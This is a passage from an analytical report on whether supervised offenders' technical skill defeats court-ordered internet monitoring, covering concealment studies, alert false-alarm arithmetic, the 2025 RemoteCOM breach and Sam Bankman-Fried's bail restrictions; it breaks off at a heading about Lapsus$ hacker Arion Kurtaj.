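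Police forces are reluctant to publish much about their monitoring. Leicestershire Police refused to say how many people the software covered, arguing that offenders could work out where they were "more or less likely to evade detection", but disclosed in the same letter that its contract was for 50. Essex Police named the product it used but would not say what it collects, also to prevent evasion. Forces have a good reason to keep such technical details secret, but a national detection rate would help offenders much less and would let outsiders judge whether the software works.

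## How technically skilled convicted online offenders are

Monitoring may seem to work because few monitored people have the skill to defeat it. Suppose monitoring software catches 70% of ordinary users' breaches but only 10% of experts', and one monitored person in ten is an expert. If everyone commits the same number of breaches, the software catches 64% of them overall. A probation service that knew only the overall figure would not suspect that the software was missing most of the experts' breaches.

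Courts and police have published little about the technical skill of the people they monitor. The closest evidence comes from studies of people arrested for or convicted of offences involving child sexual abuse material (sexual images and videos of children). Many monitored people come from this group. The studies leave out people convicted of hacking, which takes some skill.

### Concealment among people arrested in 2000 and 2006

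The National Juvenile Online Victimization studies, run by researchers at the University of New Hampshire, surveyed US police agencies about arrests in the year from July 2000 and in 2006, 2009 and 2019. *Child-Pornography Possessors Arrested in Internet-Related Crimes* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell, 2005) covers the earliest wave. The researchers asked 2,574 local, county and state agencies by post whether they had made arrests for internet-related sex crimes against minors, then interviewed investigators by telephone about a sample of the cases and some from two federal agencies. Of 612 completed interviews, 429 concerned someone who possessed child sexual abuse material. After weighting the sample to represent the whole country, the researchers estimated that police had made 1,713 arrests of such possessors that year.

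Investigators said that 20% of these people had used "sophisticated methods" to hide the material and 62% had not, and they didn't know about the other 18%. "Sophisticated" was a generous label, because it included password protection, the most common method, which 12% had used. Only 6% had used encryption, and 6% had used more than one method.

Most of the equipment was ordinary too. Investigators described 65% of those arrested as having a basic home computer and 7% as having a system that an expert would own. They rated 10% as "extremely" knowledgeable about the internet, 44% as "very", 40% as "somewhat" and 3% as "not at all". Wolak and colleagues warned that these ratings were subjective and that the investigators' own knowledge varied. An investigator who knows little about the internet may overrate an offender's knowledge. They may also overlook well-hidden files, so some of the 62%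 who were thought to have hidden nothing may have hidden files successfully.

Taken at face value, the ratings suggest many people did not use the skill they had. Investigators considered more than half of those arrested very or extremely knowledgeable, but reported concealment by only a fifth. The researchers suggested that some offenders wanted easy access to their material, and that others were not interested in the technology or did not know about it. They also said the more sophisticated offenders might have avoided detection.

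The results for 2006 were similar. Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2011), in *Child Pornography Possessors*, estimated that arrests had more than doubled to 3,672, but 19% of those arrested had used any technical method to hide material, and the share using encryption had fallen from 6% to 3%. They described people committing the crime alone at home, on commonly available equipment, with "skill levels that were easily acquired". These are the best available figures on concealment among people arrested in the United States, because 88% of eligible agencies answered the first postal survey and 87% answered the second, but they are now old.

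### A higher figure for 2019

The fourth study, *Trends in Arrests and Investigative Techniques of Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation Crimes* (Mitchell, 2025), found concealment more often. In 34.3% of 584 arrest cases, the material was password-protected or encoded to restrict access. The share was similar for people who had produced material (36.1%) and those who had only possessed it (32.9%).

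| | 2000–01 arrests | 2006 arrests | 2019 arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible agencies that responded | 88% | 87% | 55% |
| Federal cases included | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cases in the sample | 429 | 605 | 584 |
| Weighted to represent the country | Yes | Yes | No |
| What investigators reported | Any technical method of hiding material | Any technical method of hiding material | Password protection or encoding |
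| Share with concealment | 20% | 19% | 34% |
| Not known | 18% | More than 5% | 28% |

The 2019 question covered fewer methods than the earlier ones, which makes the difference look even larger. In 2000–01, at most 18% of people had used a password or encryption.

But Mitchell warned that comparisons with the earlier waves would not be reliable or valid. No federal agency took part in the fourth study, whereas a quarter of the possession cases in the first wave had begun in federal agencies. Many local agencies could not find the relevant cases in their records, and at some, the researchers had to use whichever cases an available officer could discuss. For about half of the completed cases, the researchers had no interview and relied on police reports, which were often heavily redacted.

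The missing answers alone could account for much of the apparent rise. The true share in the 2019 sample was between 34%, if none of the unknown cases involved concealment, and 63%, if all of them did. The same calculation for 2000–01 gives a range of 20% to 38%. The two ranges overlap, so it isn't certain that concealment became more common even within these samples.

### Protection that comes with the device

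Even a real rise in concealment would not show that offenders had become more skilled, because newer products switch on some protection by default. In *An integrative review of historical technology and countermeasure usage trends*, Steel, Newman and colleagues (2020) reviewed 33 papers selected from more than 4,000 search results, and criticised research on concealment for dealing inadequately with this default protection. They also found that offenders kept using technologies after other people had moved on, and adopted new ones only once these met needs specific to their offending. This does not suggest that offenders are at the forefront of technology.

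Such protection could affect the 2019 figures because offenders' devices had changed. In 2006, investigators found illegal images on a mobile phone in 1% of possession cases. In 2019, according to Mitchell, smartphones played some part in 75% of all arrest cases, including those without illegal images. An investigator who found material on a locked phone might reasonably call it password-protected, even if the owner had only followed the phone's setup instructions. Mitchell does not report how many of the 34% were such cases.

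When devices protect files by default, hidden files are a much weaker sign of skill. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 offenders, 100 are experts who always hide their files. When hiding files takes effort, only 5% of the other 900 do it, so experts are 100 of the 145 people with hidden files, or 69%. If new devices automatically protect the files of 80% of the non-experts, 820 people have hidden files and only 12% of them are experts. The share of offenders with hidden files rises from 15% to 82%, although no one has become more skilled.

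A phone's standard settings can weaken oversight by preventing an officer from examining it, whether the owner is a programmer or a novice. The detection rate then falls for both, and the difference between them may shrink. The capability gap between offender and officer does not explain this failure, because the manufacturer supplied the skill. These settings probably matter less on devices that a probation officer configures and monitors than on an undeclared phone that police find and have to examine.

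### Convicted people compared with the public

The police surveys have no comparison group, so they can't show whether 20% or 34% is unusual. Steel, Newman and colleagues (2022) surveyed both convicted people and the public for *Technical Behaviours of Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offenders*. They mailed invitations to an anonymous online survey to 2,508 people on two US sex offender registries who had been convicted within the previous ten years. Only 78 (3.1%) completed it. The comparison group was 254 members of a commercial survey panel, limited to men and gender-variant people because nearly all the convicted respondents described themselves that way.

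A response rate this low could introduce substantial bias. People careful enough to conceal their activity well might also distrust a letter promising anonymity, and anyone under a strict internet ban could not lawfully have answered online.

The survey listed measures for hiding activity, ranging from clearing a browsing history to encrypting a whole computer. Convicted respondents had used an average of 5.1 of them at some time, for any purpose, versus 3.2 in the comparison group. Of the convicted respondents, 88% had used at least one while viewing illegal material. That is far more than the 20% investigators reported for 2000–01, partly because the survey counted very simple measures.

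Two simple items on the list also account for about two-fifths of the difference between the averages for convicted respondents and the public. Of the convicted respondents, 86% had cleared their browsing history, compared with 49% of the public, and 69% had used file-sharing software, compared with 26%. People use file-sharing software mainly to obtain material.

Convicted respondents were not significantly more likely than the public to have used encryption, which takes more deliberate effort when a device does not provide it automatically. In both groups, 18% had encrypted a whole computer, while 31% of convicted respondents and 24% of the public had encrypted individual files. Because there were only 78 convicted respondents, the true rate of encrypting individual files among convicted people could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points lower to 18 points higher than among the public. Among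 the public, 5% had used one specialised method of hiding files, compared with none of the convicted respondents.

Steel and colleagues argued that offenders hid their activity mainly to relieve psychological strain, because 71% agreed that they had done it to reduce anxiety. But the statement specified anxiety "about getting caught", so it doesn't clearly separate a wish for reassurance from a wish to avoid arrest. If offenders want reassurance, they may settle for measures that would not stop a competent examiner.

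The researchers acknowledged that the survey left out protection built into devices and that some people may have adopted extra measures after being caught. Police record what someone did before arrest. By the time a probation officer supervises that person, the prosecution may have revealed exactly how investigators found the evidence, so figures from the time of arrest could understate what people under monitoring know.

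Steel, Newman and colleagues (2023) compared skill more directly in *Technical profiles of child sexual exploitation material offenders*. They also compared 78 convicted people with 254 non-offenders, using self-ratings and information about jobs, education and devices. They found no statistically significant difference in technical ability, and the convicted group was less enthusiastic about technology. They concluded that the results did not support the popular image of offenders as "technically savvy loners" who adopt new technology early.

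These are weak measures of the ability to defeat monitoring. People often misjudge their own skill, and having a degree or owning many devices does not make someone good at hiding files. The comparison is also between whole groups, while monitoring might fail only against a few experts. If one convicted person in a hundred were an expert, a random sample of 78 would contain no experts 46% of the time.

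Still, the surveys of police and of offenders both suggest that most people convicted of these offences are fairly ordinary computer users. If the people under monitoring resemble them, the record of monitoring mainly shows how well it works against ordinary users. The capability gap may nonetheless be large in some cases, because some officers, like those the British police inspectorate described, have no digital training.

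### Offenders whom police have not caught

Everyone in these studies had been caught. That matters little for describing people under monitoring, who have also been caught, but it is a serious problem for any claim about online offenders in general or about how well monitoring would work on people more skilled than those it usually covers.

Most offenders have probably never been arrested. *Identifying the Demographic and Internet Use Characteristics of Technology-Facilitated Child Sex Offenders* surveyed representative samples of men and found that 10.9% in the United States, 7.5% in Australia and 7.0% in the United Kingdom reported some form of online sexual offending against children. The definition was broad and included sexual conversations with a child as well as viewing illegal material. Even so, 10.9% of American men is more than ten million people, while the New Hampshire researchers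 estimated only 8,144 arrests for all such offences in 2009.

When so few offenders are caught, avoiding arrest cannot require much skill, so remaining uncaught is poor evidence of expertise. For example, if 98 of every 100 offenders remained uncaught and 10 of the 100 were experts, 88 of the uncaught offenders would be ordinary users even if every expert escaped.

The few who are caught may nevertheless be less skilled than the rest. Let *p* be the share of experts among all offenders and *q* their share among those caught. If an expert's chance of being caught is *r* times an ordinary offender's, then

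*q* / (1 − *q*) = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

Studies of caught offenders estimate *q* but do not directly measure *r*. The table assumes that 10% of caught offenders are experts, the same share that investigators rated as extremely knowledgeable in 2000–01.

| Expert's chance of being caught, compared with an ordinary offender's | Experts among all offenders |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 5% |
| The same | 10% |
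| Half | 18% |
| A quarter | 31% |
| A tenth | 53% |

The same sample is thus compatible with experts being either rare or the majority. The value of *r* is plausibly below 1, because concealment is meant to prevent detection. Steel and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that concealment might have kept some people out of their sample by preventing their detection or conviction.

But *r* could be higher than expected, because many arrests don't depend on defeating technical concealment. Technical skill doesn't protect an offender who shows illegal material to someone who reports it. In the first wave, 57% of people arrested for possession came to police attention through complaints from individuals outside law enforcement.

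Police priorities may also make concealment look more common among arrested offenders than it is among offenders generally. Wolak and colleagues suggested in 2011 that police, unable to investigate everyone they detected on file-sharing networks, might be choosing people with larger and more extreme collections. Those people may also be more likely to hide their files. In 2000–01, possessors who kept their material in organised collections were more likely than others to have over 1,000 images, and 31% of them had used technology to hide their material, compared with 16% of other possessors.

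Arrest figures also depend on where police look. In *Trends in Arrests for Child Pornography Possession*, Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2012) noted that the 2009 arrests might reflect an improved ability to monitor file-sharing sites. Users of a service that police watch closely will be overrepresented in the figures, whatever their skill. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, a systematic review, reports that online offenders in older studies had more education and more skilled jobs than people who had abused children in person, but cautions that this may partly reflect how police detected them.

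The data show that skilled people are sometimes caught, provided that at least some of the investigators' ratings were right. If offenders as a whole were about as skilled as the public, and skilled offenders were much less likely to be caught, convicted offenders should be noticeably less skilled than the public. Steel and colleagues found no significant difference in 2023, which is evidence against both assumptions being true. However, with 78 respondents and rough measures of skill, they could have missed a real difference.

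Their result would also be expected if offenders were more skilled than the public but the most skilled escaped, leaving a caught group that looks average. These studies don't rule that out or limit how much they might understate offenders' skill. They also don't rule out the opposite bias, in which police attention to large collections makes caught offenders look more skilled than the rest.

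## The 2025 breach of RemoteCOM and what its alert records show

RemoteCOM, a Texas company, sells monitoring software called SCOUT to officers who supervise people awaiting trial, on probation or on parole. It is probably the company that was supposed to review Brian Browder's computer activity. In September 2025 a hacker took its records and leaked them to a cybercrime forum. Press reports on the leak give an unusual view of how many alerts monitoring software sends officers and what triggers them.

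According to HackRead's *Hack of US Surveillance Provider RemoteCOM Exposes Court Data*, SCOUT records keystrokes, captures screenshots, tracks location and automatically alerts the officer when someone types certain keywords. A leaked training manual lists the kinds of people it can track, including sex offenders, stalkers, terrorists, gang members and hackers. The people monitored therefore probably include some whose offences took real technical skill, unlike most of those in the surveys of child abuse material offenders.

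### What the hacker took

Mikael Thalen, a reporter for the news site Straight Arrow News, analysed the leak. Dissent (2025) quoted his main findings in *Company that sells software for monitoring sex offenders, terrorists, and hackers*. One file had 6,896 entries with the names, job titles and contact details of people in the criminal justice system who were current or former users of RemoteCOM's services. The data suggested that officers in 49 states had used these services. Another file identified nearly 14,000 people whom SCOUT had monitored, and listed their home addresses beside the names of their probation officers.

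HackRead reported that the second file also contained more than 380,000 alerts sent to officers. *Sex offenders, terrorists, drug dealers, exposed in spyware breach* (2025), an article by the security company Malwarebytes, added that the files listed the offences people were charged with. Some of these people may not have been convicted of anything, because RemoteCOM also monitors people before trial.

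Thalen checked the data by calling a number listed for a man charged with terrorism. The man's sister answered and confirmed that RemoteCOM's software had once been on his phone. The call is good evidence that the leak was genuine, but it does not confirm the number of alerts.

RemoteCOM told Straight Arrow News that it was assessing the situation. It later told Dissent that someone had gained unauthorised access to one of its servers, "affecting contact information only", and that it would work with the FBI. That description is hard to reconcile with reports that the leaked files included alerts and criminal charges. The company did not reply when Dissent asked whether it would notify the people whose details had leaked.

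### How many alerts an officer receives

The 380,000 alerts work out to about 27 for each of the 14,000 monitored people, or about 55 for each of the 6,896 officers. Neither figure is a rate, because the period over which the alerts accumulated is unknown. RemoteCOM may also have deleted older alerts. In February 2025 a man under monitoring emailed the company to ask how long it kept his data. He told Dissent that it never answered.

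Officers' workload depends heavily on the missing period. The files listed only about two monitored people for every officer, but some officers specialise in such cases and would have many more. The table compares an average officer with a hypothetical specialist who supervises 40 monitored people, each producing the average 27 alerts.

| If the alerts accumulated over | Average officer | Specialist with 40 monitored people |
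|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 or 3 per working day | About 50 per working day |
| One year | About 1 a week | About 20 a week |
| Five years | About 1 a month | About 4 a week |

These figures treat everyone in the files as active for the whole period. Since the files include former clients and officers, the load on active officers at any one time would have been higher. Even so, if the alerts built up over several years, the average officer could easily have read all of theirs, so the total of 380,000 does not show that officers were overwhelmed.

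The average also doesn't show how unevenly alerts may be distributed. If a tenth of the people monitored produced half of the alerts, they would average about 136 each and everyone else about 15. An officer supervising several of these high-alert people would have far more to read than a colleague with the same number of cases.

### Why most alerts can be false alarms

Some of the leaked alerts flagged single words, such as "Nazi" or "sex", which a person could type while looking up a history documentary or asking a doctor a question. This is a much looser test than the one for Browder, about whom the company was meant to report only "contraband". Officers in different districts may have used different settings, however.

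No press report gives the share of RemoteCOM's alerts that were false alarms. But there is reason to expect a high share, because most of what people do on a monitored device is innocent. Even if the software rarely flags innocent activity, there is so much of it that false alarms can outnumber real ones.

In a hypothetical example, software like SCOUT monitors 10,000 sessions of computer use, of which 100 (1%) are breaches. It flags 90% of the breaches and 5% of the 9,900 innocent sessions. That produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of the 585 alerts are correct.

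More generally, let *b* be the share of sessions that are breaches, *s* the share of breaches that the software flags, and *f* the share of innocent sessions that it flags. Then

share of alerts that are real = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Invented case | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 585 | 90 | 15% |
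| Software flags every breach | 595 | 100 | 17% |
| Software flags 1% of innocent sessions, not 5% | 189 | 90 | 48% |
| Only 0.1% of sessions are breaches | 509 | 9 | 2% |

The quality of the alerts improves a great deal when the software flags fewer innocent sessions, but barely improves when it catches every breach. The last row shows that when the people under supervision behave better, a smaller share of the alerts officers receive is worth reading.

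A shorter list of keywords would produce fewer alerts and miss more breaches, but officers with limited time could catch more of them. Suppose a shorter list flags only 60% of breaches and 1% of innocent sessions, producing 159 alerts, 60 of them real. If officers have time to read only 200 alerts, they can read all 159 and find 60 breaches. With the longer list, they can read only about a third of the 585 alerts, and if they choose at random, they find about 31 breaches. They could do better with the longer list if they could tell from a summary which alerts to open first, but this is difficult if the summary is a single word.

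Probation officers in Los Angeles have described this problem with GPS tags. Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms* reports that the county had about 4,900 prohibited areas, and that people wearing the tags set off thousands of alarms a month just by moving around. John Tuchek, a probation officer, said that one train line passed enough schools to set off 10 alerts. He warned that if the false alerts continued, "we're not going to know the real ones that mean danger".

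The U.S. Courts require federal officers to respond to certain location alerts at any hour. This rule makes it more likely that someone looks at an alert, but it would be impractical if every use of a common word triggered one.

Unread alerts benefit even offenders with no technical skill. Suppose the software flags 90% of ordinary users' violations and 30% of experts', but officers read only a random third of all alerts. They then detect 10% of experts' violations and only 30% of ordinary users', even though the ordinary users hid nothing. An agency that measured only its overall detection rate might blame offenders' skill for a failure caused mostly by its own workload.

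### Breaches that raised no alert

The leaked alerts record only what SCOUT flagged. If 57,000 of the 380,000 alerts were real, the people monitored might have committed about 63,000 breaches on their monitored devices (if SCOUT flagged 90% of them) or 570,000 (if it flagged 10%). The alert file would look the same in both cases. It also leaves out whatever people did on unmonitored devices.

RemoteCOM's prices may slightly encourage people to leave devices undeclared. According to HackRead, a leaflet in the leak told supervised people that they would pay $50 to install the software on each computer and $30 on each phone, plus $35 a month per device. Someone with one computer and one phone would pay $920 in the first year, and could save about half of that by declaring only one. There is no evidence of how many people did this, and the threat of revocation presumably matters more than the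 fee.

HackRead also reported that some people in the records were labelled "tech savvy". The coverage of the leak contains no other sign that anyone recorded how skilled the monitored people were. The label suggests that RemoteCOM or the officers thought this information useful, but the coverage doesn't report how many people had the label, who assigned it or on what basis.

Comparing the number of alerts for people with and without the "tech savvy" label would be as unreliable as comparing recorded breaches, and officers may also have given the labelled group a longer list of keywords. Checking the software against the results of device searches, separately for each group, would be more informative. RemoteCOM and the probation services already hold the records for this check and would not need the leaked copy.

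Malwarebytes reported that one officer had the software installed on the phones of a sister-in-law and a fiancé. At least a few of the 14,000 people listed as monitored may therefore not have been under supervision, and their alerts would count towards the total. A handful of such cases would hardly change the averages, but they show that officers can misuse a monitoring tool as well as neglect it.

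### The security of the monitor

The man who emailed RemoteCOM in February 2025 had also asked what encryption and security protocols protected his data. Seven months later the hacker, who used the name "wikkid", described the intrusion as "one of the easiest" they had carried out. Hackers have an incentive to belittle their victims' security, so this is weak evidence that RemoteCOM's was poor. But if the claim is true, the theft did not take exceptional skill.

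The RemoteCOM leak shows that one intruder can affect everyone a company monitors. SC Media's *RemoteCOM breach compromises US court records* put the number of people affected at more than 20,000, including both officers and the people they supervised. Nobody has reported that the hacker was under supervision, so the leak is not a case of a supervised party defeating its overseer. When thousands of officers rely on the same company, the capability gap between each officer and each offender matters less than whether the company can keep intruders out.

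Other companies that hold similar data have had similar failures. BeyondMachines' *Missouri probation services provider reports data breach* describes an intrusion that Community Services of Missouri detected in July 2025, which may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of people on probation. Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* recounts how pcTattletale, which sold software for monitoring employees and children, left captured screenshots exposed in 2021 and again in 2024. These cases drew attention because something went wrong, so they don't show what proportion of monitoring companies are insecure.

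An intruder might also switch the monitoring off. Schneier on Security's *Spyware Vendor Hacked* (2023) discusses WebDetetive, a Brazilian phone-monitoring product that abusers used to spy on their victims. The hackers who broke into it said they had disconnected the victims' phones so they could no longer send new data. An intruder who did the same to a probation service's software would leave officers with no alerts about the people they supervise, and the officers might take the silence for compliance. None of the reports on RemoteCOM suggest that its hacker interfered with monitoring in this way.

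Even an intruder who only copies records can weaken later oversight. The leaked training manual and alerts could teach supervised people something about what SCOUT looks for. That knowledge, like long experience of being monitored, would help them whether or not they were good with computers. RemoteCOM could reduce the advantage by changing its settings, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

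Leaks may also make people less willing to cooperate. British police rely on volunteers for some of their monitoring, and a volunteer who hears that a company has exposed people's addresses and offences has a good reason to withdraw.

The same is true of people who report crimes. Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* describes the theft of more than 8.3 million records from P3 Global Intel, a company that collects tips for police forces, schools and the US military. The records, which run to November 2025, include personal details of people who had been promised anonymity. P3's parent company said it had not confirmed that anyone had accessed sensitive information, but one man told the news site that he had sent a tip found in the data.

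Complaints from individuals led to more than half of the US possession arrests in the 2000–01 survey. If leaks discouraged people from reporting offences, police would detect fewer offences by both skilled and unskilled offenders. Nobody has yet shown that the P3 leak had this effect.

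## Sam Bankman-Fried's bail conditions

In February 2023, Judge Lewis Kaplan asked in open court whether the people enforcing an internet restriction understood the technology it covered, which judges rarely do. The defendant was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Prosecutors accused him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and he pleaded not guilty. He was awaiting trial at his parents' home in Palo Alto, California, on a $250 million bond, with an ankle monitor and full access to the internet. His overseers were Kaplan, the prosecutors and Pretrial Services, the agency that supervises federal defendants before trial.

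### The message and the VPN

On 15 January, Bankman-Fried wrote to Ryne Miller, the general counsel of FTX US, whom prosecutors planned to call as a witness. He suggested that the two of them "use each other as resources" or "at least vet things with each other", according to CBS News' *Judge suggests jail to hinder Sam Bankman-Fried's electronics use*. He sent the message by email and through Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically.

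Prosecutors saw the message as a possible attempt to influence a witness. In a letter to the court that August, Bankman-Fried's lawyers, Cohen and Everdell (2023), said he was offering to help with FTX's bankruptcy and that Miller had contacted him on Signal first. They argued that tampering would have made no sense because Miller would "certainly report" any contact. Sending the message took no technical skill, and no bail condition yet prohibited Signal or contact with former colleagues. Kaplan restricted both on 1 February 2023.

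Prosecutors and defence lawyers then agreed on looser terms. Fortune reported that the deal would have let Bankman-Fried use WhatsApp, which is also encrypted, if he installed monitoring software on his phone. Kaplan rejected the deal at a hearing on 9 February, and Harper's (2023) printed part of the transcript. He asked whether some of the apps the prosecutors wanted to allow could delete messages automatically. The prosecutor didn't know of such a feature and said, "I may not understand the full scope of all of these different applications." One defence lawyer deferred to a younger colleague, who could not say whether iMessage deleted messages by default.

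Many ordinary users could have answered these questions about settings in popular apps, so the hearing is better evidence of what the lawyers didn't know than of Bankman-Fried's skill. Prosecutors had negotiated a restriction without being sure what it would allow. Kaplan told both sides that their comfort with it "doesn't necessarily make me comfortable", as Law & Crime's *'There is a solution'* (2023) reported.

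Prosecutors also discovered that Bankman-Fried had used a virtual private network (VPN) on 29 January and again on 12 February, three days after the hearing on encryption. A VPN encrypts internet traffic and sends it through another computer, making it harder for outsiders to see what someone does online. Cohen and Everdell said he was watching American football through a subscription he had bought in the Bahamas. The dates match two championship games and the Super Bowl, so the explanation is plausible, but they don't prove that he did nothing else. No condition prohibited VPNs at the time, though Kaplan soon added one.

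### An expert for the judge

By the next hearing, on 16 February, prosecutors were calling Bankman-Fried "a technologically sophisticated person" with the ability and inclination to find workarounds. Kaplan was more worried about Bankman-Fried's parents' house, which might contain many devices that the government would not be tracking. He asked why he should "set him loose in this garden of electronic devices" and suggested that jail might be the solution.

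Kaplan also wanted his own technical advice. The defence agreed to pay for a security expert who would work only for the judge, according to CNN (2023). Lee reported in *On FTX Bankman Fried October Trial Reaffirmed As Zoom and Pen Registers* that both sides proposed two candidates, Edward Stroz at $695 an hour and Michael McGowan at $650. Stroz had spent 15 years at the FBI before moving into private digital forensics. Hiring either man would have narrowed the capability gap and given Kaplan an adviser with no stake in the lawyers' deal.

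It isn't clear that Kaplan ever used an independent consultant. His final order mentions one only with the qualifier "to the extent the Court avails itself", and gives most of the technical work to a consultant retained by Bankman-Fried.

On 3 March, the two sides proposed a basic phone without internet access and a laptop limited to approved websites. A week later, Judge Kaplan still wasn't satisfied. Del Valle (2023), in *Judge concerned Sam Bankman-Fried is too ‘technologically savvy,’ could find a way*, quoted him as saying that a determined and inventive defendant "could find a way around it and conceivably not get caught". Kaplan only suspected that Bankman-Fried was technically skilled, and nobody had tested him. Kaplan also noticed that, without any technical skill, Bankman-Fried could use the basic phone to say anything he would otherwise have put in an email.

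### The final terms

Kaplan signed the final order on 28 March (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023). It went far beyond the standard release conditions and covered other people's devices as well as Bankman-Fried's.

| What the order covered | Main restrictions | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| His phone | No internet; only voice calls and text messages | The defence gave the government the phone's identifying details |
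| His laptop | Only approved websites and programs; no USB storage; no administrator rights; software that logged his activity | The defence's consultant, at least three times a week |
| His parents' three computers and two phones | Passwords kept from him; monitoring software that photographed the user every five minutes | Pretrial Services could request the photographs |
| Visitors | A metal-detector check; devices left with a guard; a signed log; cameras at every door | A guard from a company hired by the defence; Pretrial Services could see the video |

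The laptop's approved list included 23 entries for personal use, such as news sites, Netflix and DoorDash, as well as others for preparing his defence. He could use Python, a programming language, to read FTX's code. He had to use a VPN to reach FTX's transaction database, and it connected to nothing else. An overseer can therefore restrict a defendant's activity by configuring the VPN, even though one the defendant chooses may hide it.

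Like confining people to standard devices, an approved list makes a capability gap matter less. If the laptop can't run a messaging app, nobody has to understand how the app deletes messages.

Bankman-Fried's side supplied much of the oversight, which was the weaker part of the arrangement. His lawyers controlled the activity logs, and his consultant reviewed them. The consultant had to report possible breaches promptly, but Pretrial Services could request the logs only if it had a reasonable suspicion. If the consultant missed a breach, officers might never have had grounds to request the logs. There is no evidence that this happened, but an expert working for the judge would have been a useful second check.

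The order was due to take effect within a week, but Kaplan extended the deadline to 11 April because the new devices had not arrived. The order also required software to photograph anyone using the parents' phones, but the defence lawyers then wrote that the software "does not, in fact, have this capability". The Block's *New phone rules, who dis?* (2023) describes the replacement terms that Kaplan approved in late April. The software would record keystrokes and take screenshots, a consultant would review them at least three times a week, and the parents would list their apps and stop using Signal.

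Despite two months of argument about technology, the court ordered a function that the software lacked. Bankman-Fried had already retained his consultant when Kaplan signed the order, so having an expert available was not enough. Someone needed to test the software first, as McDaniel advises probation officers to do.

The replacement gave a better record of what someone did on the phone but made it harder to tell who did it. A photograph can show that Bankman-Fried is the user, but a reviewer with only keystrokes and screenshots has to infer whether he or one of his parents was typing.

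### Why Kaplan revoked bail

On 20 July, *The New York Times* published an article about the private writings of Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend. Ellison had run his trading firm, Alameda Research, and was due to testify against him. Bankman-Fried had invited the reporter to his parents' house and shown him some of her writings.

The visit followed the procedure in the bail order. In a letter two days after the article appeared, Cohen and Everdell (2023) said a guard had screened the reporter for devices and entered his name in the visitor log. They also said the documents did not come from the evidence prosecutors had supplied, which a separate order protected. Prosecutors told the court that Bankman-Fried had asked for access to Google Drive to review evidence and then used it to give Ellison's documents to the newspaper. The bail order allowed Google's applications,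 and the defence used Google Drive to share information with clients.

On 11 August, Kaplan revoked bail and sent Bankman-Fried to jail. His written order found probable cause to believe that Bankman-Fried had attempted witness tampering while on release, and concluded that no conditions would make it safe to release him (Kaplan, 2023). At the hearing, Kaplan cited the January message to Miller and the disclosure of Ellison's writings as the attempts. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, but an appeals court upheld the decision in September.

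Neither attempt involved technical evasion. Bankman-Fried sent the message through two ordinary services that he was then free to use, and showed the documents to a visitor in person. He might have hidden something by technical means only when he used the VPN, and Judge Kaplan asked how that had violated the bail conditions. Lee (2023) reports in *Bankman-Fried Bail Revoked Now in Jail as US Says Required to Drop* that the judge treated the VPN use as a sign of Bankman-Fried's "mindset", because he tended to go right up to the limit of what was allowed. Attempted tampering would break the general rule against committing crimes on release, but prosecutors did not base their case on a breach of his device restrictions.

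His lawyer Mark Cohen argued that prosecutors knew about the meeting only because Bankman-Fried had complied with his conditions. That is doubtful, because the defence itself wrote in a July letter that prosecutors raised the matter after someone told them the article was coming. The visitor log may only have confirmed what they already suspected. Prosecutor Danielle Sassoon replied that Bankman-Fried had met the reporter in person to deceive the authorities, since he and the reporter had previously talked by phone. That may be true, but meeting someone in person takes no computer skill.

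### Harm through permitted channels

The bail order barred Bankman-Fried from contacting Ellison without a lawyer present, but he could still reach her through a newspaper article. If he meant to intimidate her, which Kaplan thought likely enough to justify jail, the device restrictions did nothing to stop him. Detecting every violation of those restrictions would not have helped, because they did not prohibit showing papers to an approved visitor.

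Restrictions on devices may also lead defendants to cause the same harm by other means. Suppose a hypothetical defendant would make ten attempts to intimidate witnesses online, and the restrictions block nine. If the defendant makes six of those nine in person or by phone instead, seven attempts remain. The restrictions would block 90% of the online attempts but reduce the total by only 30%.

The court could have restricted Bankman-Fried's communications further. As an alternative to jail, prosecutors proposed keeping him at home with no visitors and almost no internet access, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried Jailed Ahead of Trial* (2023). They also wanted to block Google Drive. The defence offered to accept an order against talking to the press, but Kaplan doubted that anyone could define the press clearly enough to avoid further disputes.

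Each of these channels also had a legitimate use. Bankman-Fried needed to see evidence and talk to his lawyers, and he had some right to answer bad publicity. A more skilled overseer might have written better device restrictions, but would still have had to decide which visitors and files to allow.

### Whether other courts could do the same

There is some evidence that outside expertise and narrow access made supervision of the devices themselves more effective. The new devices were due by 11 April, and prosecutors did not accuse Bankman-Fried of defeating their controls in the four months before Kaplan revoked bail. But this evidence is weak because it covers one person for four months, and especially because his own consultant was reviewing the logs. Sassoon also told the court that he was "effectively unsupervised" on his increasingly frequent trips to New York, because the conditions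 had been designed for Palo Alto.

Most defendants couldn't afford such close oversight. Three one-hour reviews a week by a consultant charging $650 an hour, the lower of the two rates proposed for the judge's expert, would cost about $101,000 a year. RemoteCOM's monthly fee comes to $420 a year for one device. The guards, cameras and months of lawyers' time would add to the cost. International Business Times' *SBF's Bail Conditions Could Include Electronic Device Usage, Internet Access Restrictions* (2023) quotes a reporter as saying Kaplan observed that internet access isn't guaranteed to defendants who "aren't living with their parents in Palo Alto". A poorer defendant whom a judge distrusted as much would probably have gone to jail sooner.

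However, the most useful restrictions were probably also the cheapest. A phone without internet and a laptop limited to approved sites remove many opportunities for a breach, leaving less for an expensive expert to watch. Another court could copy most of Kaplan's order at little cost, as long as somebody checked that the monitoring software could do what the order required.

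## Hackers under internet bans

Judge Kaplan suspected that Sam Bankman-Fried could get around his device restrictions, but nobody found out whether he could. The skill of Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager in the hacking group Lapsus$, is much less in doubt. In September 2022, while on bail and banned from the internet, he broke into the systems of three large companies. The case seems to show that an internet ban can't stop a skilled hacker.

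### Three hacks from a hotel

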